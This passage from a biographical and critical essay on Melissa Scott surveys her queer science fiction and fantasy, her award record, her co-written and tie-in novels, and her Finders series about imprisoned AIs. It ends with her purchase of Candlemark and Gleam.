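Scott has described all her books as written from a queer perspective, and in 2016 she explained to Lauren what she meant. For years she kept a quotation on her office wall from *The Celluloid Closet*, Vito Russo's history of homosexuality in film, which defined the closet as "translating one's natural impulses into a heterosexual language". She said that, for her, an LGBT novel is best defined by the reverse, writing from an LGBT point of view and in the language of that point of view, "without translation".

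The definition depends more on how a story is told than on who is in it. Scott did not think a story had to be about LGBT characters to qualify, though she wanted such characters at the centre of their own story, and preferably more than one of them, because "we don't exist in a vacuum". *Trouble and Her Friends* meets this condition, as its title indicates. The definition also helps to explain the reviewers' discomfort. An author who is translating will stop to account for a lesbian hacker to readers who don't expect one. Scott takes her for granted, and readers used to such explanations may feel that something is being pressed on them.

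Scott told Thornton that *Trouble* was the best thing she had written up to then and her first book to get any attention outside science fiction. It was also the first that gay, lesbian and women's bookstores carried widely. She gave a number of readings in these shops to people who knew nothing about the genre, let alone cyberpunk, and had to find ways of making it seem "not scary or too hard". At a couple of the readings she realised that the shop was the only place where local lesbians could get together, so it hardly mattered who was reading or from what. She wanted to give them a good time in return for their welcome.

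Science fiction readers showed less enthusiasm. Five of the novels that Scott published with Tor between 1995 and 2000 placed between 20th and 30th in the annual *Locus* readers' poll, but *Trouble* does not appear among her results there.

### Programs in the wild

*Night Sky Mine* (1996) depicts the networks as a wilderness rather than a frontier town. Scott told Thornton that she was looking for new metaphors, and she settled on programs complex enough to behave like living organisms. In the novel, these programs have spread through the networks and evolved into an ecology of their own, and people know them by the names and shapes of animals and mythical creatures. The heroine, Ista Kelly, is a foundling, the only survivor of a raid on an asteroid mine. She is training as a "hypothecary", someone who catches and adapts these programs for a living, and she becomes involved with two outsiders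 investigating another mine.

The ecologist Thomas Ray explored a similar idea in his research. Around 1990 he built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time. Some soon evolved into parasites on the others. Scott does not mention Tierra in her account of the book, but she and Ray both took the comparison between programs and living things seriously.

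If programs are spells, the expert is a wizard who knows the right words, and somebody must have written them. *Night Sky Mine* treats programs as animals, which makes the expert more like a hunter or a stockbreeder. Ista needs to know what a program feeds on and what it will do when cornered, and the question of who wrote it may have no answer. The expert loses some of the sorcerer's glamour, and a company can more easily treat any damage as an act of nature. Scott keeps the question of whether a program is alive separate from the question in *Dreamships* of whether it is a person. Venya built Manfred to seem like a person, but a program in *Night Sky Mine* can be alive without anyone supposing that it has rights.

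### Jazz and false news

By the time Scott wrote *The Jazz* (2000), computer networks were no longer only for specialists. She told Thornton that in the 1980s and early 1990s it took some technical skill just to find a bulletin board, but now everybody was on the web, and being there didn't mean you had mastered anything. So the characters in *The Jazz* manipulate information, whereas Trouble and Cerise manipulated code.

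Scott described the book to *Locus* while she was still working on it. Its premise was that everything on the net is "just jazz", a made-up story or somebody's joke that has run wild, and that jazz is also an art form. Her example was a story that Schoenberg's twelve-tone music had been a tool for Nazi spies. People write such stories for fun, and the unhip take them seriously. A film company owns a program that can analyze a piece of jazz and identify its subtext and the writer's real intent. The company values the program because, as a side effect, it can predict whether a film will be a hit. A sixteen-year-old boy steals it, then panics about what will happen to him and his parents. Scott noticed that the book's structure was becoming rather like that of *The Wizard of Oz*, and in the finished novel the boy's protector goes by Tin Lizzy. Clute praises the resulting chase across America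 as well executed. *Locus* put the novel on its recommended list for 2000, according to the Odyssey Writing Workshop.

The program matters because a joke and a lie can consist of the same words. Jazz works as an art only while the audience has to judge the performer's intent for itself. A machine that identified the intent would spoil the game for those in the know and protect everyone else from being fooled. It would also show a studio, or anybody else with something to sell, which reactions a story triggers.

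Scott's one regret about the book is that she did not push the idea "nearly far enough". She had seen invented news as far more benign than it turned out to be. Her metaphor may have misled her, much as the example of ancient spearmen misled the tacticians in her dissertation. Calling a false story jazz emphasizes the skill of the person who invents it and treats those who believe it as people who don't understand the music, but it leaves out people who invent stories and want others to believe them.

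### The Lambda and Spectrum record

*Trouble and Her Friends* won Scott her first Lambda Literary Award after three earlier novels had reached the final five. Lambda Literary (1991) named *Mighty Good Road* a finalist for lesbian science fiction and fantasy, and Lambda Literary (1993) did the same for *Dreamships*. The prize had merged its lesbian and gay men's categories by the time Lambda Literary (1994) listed *Burning Bright*. The merged category also suited *Shadow Man*, whose hero would have been hard to place in either of the earlier ones.

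The record below combines Lambda's lists with the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Gaylactic Spectrum Awards All Nominees*, which covers Scott's Spectrum results up to 2019. *Night Sky Mine* is in neither source.

| Work | Published | Lambda Award | Spectrum Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mighty Good Road* | 1990 | 1991: finalist | – |
| *Dreamships* | 1992 | 1993: finalist | – |
| *Burning Bright* | 1993 | 1994: finalist | – |
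| *Trouble and Her Friends* | 1994 | 1995: won | – |
| *Shadow Man* | 1995 | 1996: won (tie) | 1999: won People's Choice, nominated for Hall of Fame; 2003: won Hall of Fame |
| *The Jazz* | 2000 | – | 2001: nominated |
| *Point of Dreams* (with Lisa A. Barnett) | 2001 | 2002: won | 2002: nominated |
| "The Rocky Side of the Sky" (story) | 2008 | – | 2010: won (tie) |
| "One Horse Town" (story) | 2008 | – | 2010: nominated |
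| *Point of Knives* | 2012 | – | 2013: nominated |
| *Death by Silver* (with Amy Griswold) | 2013 | 2014: won | 2014: won |
| *Fairs' Point* | 2014 | – | 2015: won |
| *Finders* | 2018 | – | 2019: nominated |
| *Point of Sighs* | 2018 | – | 2019: nominated |
| *Five Planes* (with Don Sakers) | 2018 | – | 2019: nominated |

Scott has won five Spectrum Awards for four works. Anyone who credits her with four awards is probably counting *Shadow Man*, which won twice, only once. Locus' *Gaylactic Awards* (2003) explains that the Spectrum Awards began in 1999 with works from the year before. *Shadow Man* was therefore too old for the novel prize and won in other categories.

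Sources disagree about several of the Lambda results. The Odyssey biography dates the prize for *Point of Dreams* to 2001, when the book came out, but Lambda Literary lists it among the winners of 2002. The Locus foundation's summary of Scott's career omits the nomination for *Dreamships* and so counts six Lambda nominations instead of seven. Lambda has published two versions of its list for 1996, the year of the tie. One marks both *Shadow Man* and Nicola Griffith's *Slow River* as winners, and the other marks only *Shadow Man*. The awards database records a tie.

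## Co-written novels, television tie-ins and small presses, 1988–2026

*Point of Dreams*, which won Scott her third Lambda award, was the last of three novels she published with her partner, Lisa A. Barnett. The first was *The Armor of Light* (1988), a historical fantasy about England and Scotland in the 1590s. In Nicoll's summary in *Reviews by Contributor*, the novel begins when the astrologer John Dee warns the ageing Elizabeth I that a British monarch will be beheaded in the next century unless somebody acts. Charles I was beheaded in 1649. The affair centres on his father, James VI of Scotland, who is Elizabeth's heir and the target of a magical plot. The poet and soldier Sir Philip Sidney and the playwright Christopher Marlowe travel north to deal with the plot.

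In reality Sidney died of a battle wound in 1586 and Marlowe of a stab wound in 1593, so the novel is an alternate history as well as a fantasy. Much of its magic is what educated people of the time believed in. The real Dee chose the date of Elizabeth's coronation by the stars, and the real James thought witches had raised storms against his ship. Scott and Barnett assume both men were right about magic, much as Scott had assumed in the Silence Leigh books that alchemy worked.

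The Astreiant series starts with *Point of Hopes* (1995). Astreiant is an invented city in an invented kingdom, so SF Encyclopedia is mistaken in listing *The Armor of Light* as the first novel in the series.

### Police work by the stars

In *Point of Hopes*, somebody is stealing children in the city of Astreiant while the kingdom's powerful people worry that the childless queen has not named an heir. Nicolas Rathe, a pointsman (roughly, a police officer), and Philip Eslingen, a mercenary soldier, join forces to find the thief. A "point" is both a city district and its police station.

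The pointsmen serve the queen's law, but anyone who brings them a case is supposed to tip them. *Scott, Melissa -- Point of Knives* notes that nobody there considers this bribery, and welcomes the authors' choice not to simply move American cops to fantasyland. Many early modern officials lived on fees, so a historian would find the arrangement less strange than a reader of modern detective stories might. Women hold most positions of authority. Out in Print's *Point of Hearts* (2025) explains that the people of Astreiant think women ought to run the city council, the guilds and the police stations because they rule the home. Same-sex couples are as ordinary as any others.

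Astrology works in Astreiant, and it has become a trade with its own specialists. One character in a later book, *Fairs' Point*, casts horoscopes for racing dogs, a useful service in a city where people like to bet.

Magic gives Rathe new kinds of evidence, but it can also make a case harder to prove. In *Point of Dreams* (2001), he and Eslingen suspect someone of murder and have to stop a plot against the queen. *Cynthia Ward reviews Scott & Barnett's Point of Dreams* (2013) notes that they can't find a motive strong enough to convince Rathe's superiors. They also have to persuade the city's magists, its experts in magic, that a system of magic long dismissed as false is real, and they can't find the one working spell-book.

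Scott told the Odyssey Writing Workshop in 2021 that in a fantasy mystery she has to plant the crucial clues and also make them plausible in the story's world. Unlike a candlestick in an ordinary detective story, the magic in an Astreiant novel is unfamiliar to readers, so they need to learn what it can do before the solution depends on it, preferably without noticing why they are learning it.

### The gap after 2001

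Scott published no new novel between *Point of Dreams* and 2010. Clute's checklist of her books in SF Encyclopedia has 22 novels and novellas from 2010 to 2025, twelve of them with a co-author, against 19 novels from 1984 to 2000. (Neither figure includes *The Rule of Five*, a space opera serial that she started with Don Sakers in 2016.) Clute is therefore wrong to call her "relatively inactive since about 2000". He probably wrote the remark in about 2012, since he also says that *Lost Things*, published that year, "may begin a series", while the checklist now gives all five volumes. The remark would be more accurate if it were only about science fiction, since apart from tie-ins she published no solo science fiction novel between *The Jazz* in 2000 and *Finders* in 2018.

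Scott told Thornton that queer science fiction and fantasy had flourished from the late 1980s through the 1990s, at large publishers as well as small ones. Around 2001, she said, "everything seemed to change". Publishers let modestly profitable books go out of print when they would once have kept them on sale, and they looked for new ones with the widest possible appeal. That seemed to exclude many writers outside the majority, and those whom publishers did take on told stories that mainstream readers already knew. Some of the writers on the Lambda lists of the 1990s lost their publishers or left the field.

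A review of one of Scott's later books in the online magazine Strange Horizons attributed her absence partly to Barnett's illness and Scott's own health problems. Barnett died of breast cancer in 2006. Both explanations are probably true. But Scott was talking about the genre in general. She gave no sales figures and did not say that anyone had rejected one of her books.

She thought the market improved again in about 2012 or 2013. Readers, particularly of young adult fiction, were asking for more diverse books, and e-books let small presses publish queer fiction without needing the profits a large publisher would. People could also buy it online without coming out to a bookseller. Her own output fits these dates, with five novels in 2013 alone, all from small presses and four of them co-written.

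### Recovering a shared voice

Scott told Lauren that the voice of the Astreiant novels was very different from her own or Barnett's, and that she feared she could never recapture what Barnett had brought to it. For a long time even thinking of going back was painful. Eventually staying away became painful too, and Steve Berman, her editor at Lethe Press, gently encouraged her to consider at least one more book.

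She began with a novella, *Point of Knives* (2012), which takes place between the first two novels and tells how Rathe and Eslingen became lovers, which had originally happened offstage. They investigate the murders of an old man, Grandad Steen, and his son, apparently over some treasure. The novella was a sensible way to test herself. She and Barnett had already settled the city, the characters and the outcome of the love affair, so Scott could concentrate on how the book should sound. Locus' *When the Stars Are Right* (2012) found the culprit less surprising than the one in *Point of Hopes*, but admired how Scott alternated between the two men's points of view.

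*Fairs' Point* (2014) was harder because Scott and Barnett had plotted most of it before Barnett fell ill but were stuck on one development, which Scott now had to settle alone. She said that if Barnett's ghost ever haunted her, it would be for this choice. She was pleased with the result, and its Spectrum Award meant a great deal to her because she had sustained the voice through a whole novel.

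The book opens just before the city's dog races. Eslingen has lent money to a nobleman who went bankrupt, and his share of the assets is a terrier, which he decides to race. The astrologer who casts the dogs' horoscopes has disappeared. Ward (2014), in *Cynthia Ward reviews Melissa Scott*, explains that Rathe suspects foul play but can't investigate, because the case belongs to another station, whose officers see no cause for alarm. Then the missing men turn up dead. Somebody has found out how to move silver by combining astrology with alchemy, and the real target must be the winnings that the bookmakers pay out on the last day. If that much money vanished, people would riot and some would die. The other station doesn't believe this and forbids Rathe and Eslingen to act.

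*Point of Sighs* (2018) was the first full-length novel in the series that Barnett had not helped to plot. In it, the youngest man of a tea-trading family is accused of murder. Bourke (2018), in *Liz Bourke Reviews Point of Sighs by Melissa Scott*, enjoyed the novel enormously and thought that even the minor characters seemed to have lives outside the story.

*Point of Hearts* followed seven years later, in 2025. Aristocrats arriving in the city for a royal wedding stir up the Levellers, republicans who share their name with radicals of the English Civil War. A riot breaks out in the pleasure district, Rathe is hurt, and his enemies accuse him of starting it because he once sympathised with the Levellers. Eslingen now commands a new City Guard, which polices the nobility. Rathe would prefer one force and one law for everybody, so the lovers' quarrels over jurisdiction are now also about whether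 nobles should answer to the same police as their servants.

### Jo Graham and Amy Griswold

With Jo Graham, Scott wrote *The Order of the Air*, five occult adventures about a group of American aviators between the world wars. *Lost Things* (2012) involves gods beneath Lake Nemi, near Rome, which Mussolini's government drained at the end of the 1920s to recover two of Caligula's ships. The later books stay as close to real events. Nicoll recounts that in *Steel Blues* (2013) President Hoover gives the small carriers' airmail contracts to four large companies, which almost ruins the heroes' firm, Gilchrist Aviation. *Silver Bullet* (2014) begins three days after Roosevelt defeats Hoover and features armed fascists and strange machines. *Wind Raker* followed later that year, and *Oath Bound* (2016) takes the characters into Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. In 2019 Scott and Graham were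 planning a sixth volume, *Fire Season*, but it had not appeared by the spring of 2025.

Scott's other regular co-writer was Amy Griswold. Their *Death by Silver* (2013), which won a Lambda and a Spectrum Award, is set in a Victorian London where, as Scott put it to Lauren, magic is "as fussy and complex as any other Victorian profession". Ned Mathey makes his living by magic, and his friend Julian Lynes is a private detective. Their case leads dangerously back to the past they share. They return in *A Death at the Dionysus Club* (2014).

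Scott told Thornton that she and her co-author first agree on a solid outline and discuss any changes very early. In her solo work she has what she calls a bad habit of considering drastic changes all the way through, and she can't do that to somebody else. The two always write separately. Each picks scenes, writes them and sends them to the other for comment, and when this goes well, each builds on the other's latest work. The work tends to go faster than writing alone, and if one of them gets stuck, the other can keep going, though it is "a lot less fun" when both get stuck at once.

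She also insists on a signed agreement. She told the Odyssey Writing Workshop that co-authors should assume one or both of them will drop dead and their heirs will hate each other. She has needed such an agreement only once, on a project she did not name. It turned a possible legal mess into something "merely unpleasant" and saved the book.

### Other people's universes

Scott began writing tie-ins in the early 1990s, when an editor at Pocket Books asked if she was a fan of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*. She proposed *Proud Helios* (1995), a novel about space pirates. The editor had sworn not to publish any, but within a week he called to say she had changed his mind. A *Star Trek: Voyager* novel, *The Garden*, followed in 1997. Since her return, tie-ins have been a reliable source of up-front money while publishers' advances have shrunk.

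In exchange, she gives up control. The rights holder approves a detailed outline, which she can't change without permission, and later reviews the finished manuscript. Her proposal for a short story about Hera Syndulla, a pilot in *Star Wars Rebels*, was as long as the proposals for some of her novels. Every *Star Trek* book has to end where it began, so its plot can't change the characters permanently. The owners of *Stargate* insisted on a PG-13 rating, and the novelists had to be more discreet about relationships than the television writers had been. The heroine of the animated series *gen:LOCK* swears constantly, but Scholastic, which published Scott's novel *Storm Warning* (2020), allowed nothing stronger than "hell" or "damn".

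*Stargate Atlantis: Legacy* gave her much more freedom. The television series, about an expedition to a city in another galaxy, ended in 2009, and Scott, Graham and Griswold proposed six novels to continue the story as a "virtual sixth season". The publisher, Fandemonium, was enthusiastic. Scott did not expect the studio, MGM, to agree, but it did, presumably because there were no new episodes for the novels to contradict. The authors could make lasting changes, and MGM let them include a minor lesbian character, which Scott said had been much harder in earlier tie-ins. She co-wrote four of the books, beginning with *Homecoming* (2010).

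Scott thinks writing tie-ins corrected two of her weaknesses. Her characters had tended to sound too much alike, and tie-ins forced her to listen to how actors spoke. David Nykl played the scientist Radek Zelenka with a slight accent that she couldn't convey through spelling, but she noticed that he used few contractions. When she cut most of them from Zelenka's dialogue, it sounded like him. She had also been reluctant to state emotions directly, but readers buy tie-ins partly to find out what familiar characters feel.

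*A Player's Heart*, published by Choice of Games, is a 222,000-word text game about an all-female theatre company. Scott's editors told her never to specify what the player's character felt. She did her own coding, and for one society party she wrote 24 possible performances, each with three possible outcomes. She had developed the setting years before but could never make it work as a novel.

### The war with the AIs

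Scott returned to original science fiction with *Finders* (December 2018). It grew out of two stories she had written for anthologies edited by Athena Andreadis, a molecular neurobiologist who also ran the small press Candlemark and Gleam. Scott told Thornton that she had struggled to keep the first story under 10,000 words.

Long before the novel opens, the Ancestors built AIs with almost godlike powers. The AIs went to war with their makers, who barely managed to imprison them before civilisation collapsed into the first Long Dark. Salvagers among the Ancestors' descendants now search the ruins for colour-coded "Elements", which power most of humanity's technology and make it possible to navigate between the stars.

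Cassilde Sam, a salvager, is dying of an incurable disease and wants one last big find to provide for her partner, Dai Winter. She reluctantly takes back Summerlad Ashe, a scholar and their former lover, who fought against them in a recent war. When raiders attack their site and wound her, Ancestral technology gives her a "Gift", a change in her blood that heals her and may make her immortal. According to Library Journal's *Finders*, the man behind the attack is Ashe's former employer, John Vertrage, who wants to use Ashe's knowledge to release the imprisoned AIs. Cassilde has to stop him, while one of the AIs tells her its own version of the war in dreams. Tankard, in *FINDERS by Melissa Scott*, calls her a reverse Pandora, since her task is to keep the AIs imprisoned.

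Scott knew that a miracle cure could seem like cheating. After Barnett's death she had a recurring dream in which Barnett was alive and wanted her to justify everything she had done since, such as selling their house. She used the dream as a guide when writing Cassilde, who may live for ever but can never forget what it was like to be dying.

*Fallen* (2023) is set earlier, when civilisation has recovered from the AI War but lacks much of what the Ancestors knew. The AIs are trapped in "the possible", another dimension that starships cross to travel between systems, so every voyage passes through enemy territory. Nic en Doroney, a freighter captain, uses an illegal Ancestral device to bargain with one of them for safe passage. In the excerpt on StoryBundle's *Fallen by Melissa Scott*, this AI, called Beast, refuses the few hundred grams of matter she offers and wants to "taste" her passenger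 and former lover, Rejane Novilis, who is very willing. If Nic refuses, Beast may withdraw its protection or betray the ship to the other AIs.

Beast is curious, it laughs, and it can tell what Rejane wants before she admits it, so nobody has to prove that it has a mind, as Jian and Lyardin tried to do with Manfred in *Dreamships*. Nic needs Beast's help, but its kind has already destroyed human society once, and she has to judge how far it will keep a bargain. Rejane then persuades Nic to experiment on one of the most powerful Ancestral artifacts, whose purpose everyone has forgotten, with explosive results.

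Publishers Weekly liked the settings of *Fallen* (2023) but called the novel "middling". Unexplained names from before the war bewildered the reviewer, who also complained that much of the romance took place out of sight. Some of the confusion may arise because Scott has not yet told the beginning of the story. In 2019 she planned a third novel, *Firstborn*, to show how treachery among the Ancestors started the AI War, and a fourth, *Keepers*, in which Cassilde and her partners would deal with the AIs still left at the end of *Finders*. Her plans do change, though. At that stage the heroine of *Fallen* was Gueninen Mur, whose orders were to bring Rejane back or kill her.

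Candlemark and Gleam also published two fantasies by Scott. *Water Horse* (2021) is about a queer trickster king who tries to twist his prophesied fate to save his people. In *The Master of Samar* (2023), a travelling cursebreaker inherits his family's house in a city that resembles Venice and discovers someone is unravelling the curses that hold the place together.

### Candlemark and Gleam

In March 2025 Scott bought the press, which Kate Sullivan had founded in 2010 and Andreadis had owned since 2015. Scott wrote online, "So. I have acquired a small press..." Andreadis replied that she couldn't have left it in more loving or capable hands. Scott already had some experience as an editor, having read more than sixty stories for *Heiresses of Russ 2014*, an anthology of the year's best lesbian science fiction and fantasy.

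Locus' *Candlemark & Gleam Sold* reported that the press expected to publish books by Martha Hood, Jo Graham and Justin Robinson in 2025 and planned to open to submissions in 2026. The press had closed to most new authors two years before Scott took over. A notice quoted in Authors Publish's *Candlemark & Gleam* (2023) attributed the closure to a queue of good manuscripts and "the problems created by ChatGPT".

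Under Scott, the press has also published a revised edition of Sarah Avery's *Tales from Rugosa Coven*, apparently in spring 2026. The book, a set of three linked novellas about modern Wiccans on the Jersey Shore, had won a Mythopoeic Fantasy Award in 2015 and then gone out of print.

Scott's own backlist is with another small publisher, Queen of Swords Press in Minneapolis. It published *Point of Hearts* the same month she bought Candlemark and Gleam, and has reissued the rest of the Astreiant series and both Griswold novels. Queen of Swords Press (2025) announced an e-book of the complete Astreiant series for 15 December 2025, and soon afterwards reminded Worldcon members that the series was eligible for the 2026 Hugo Award for Best Series. Scott does not appear to have published a new novel in 2026.
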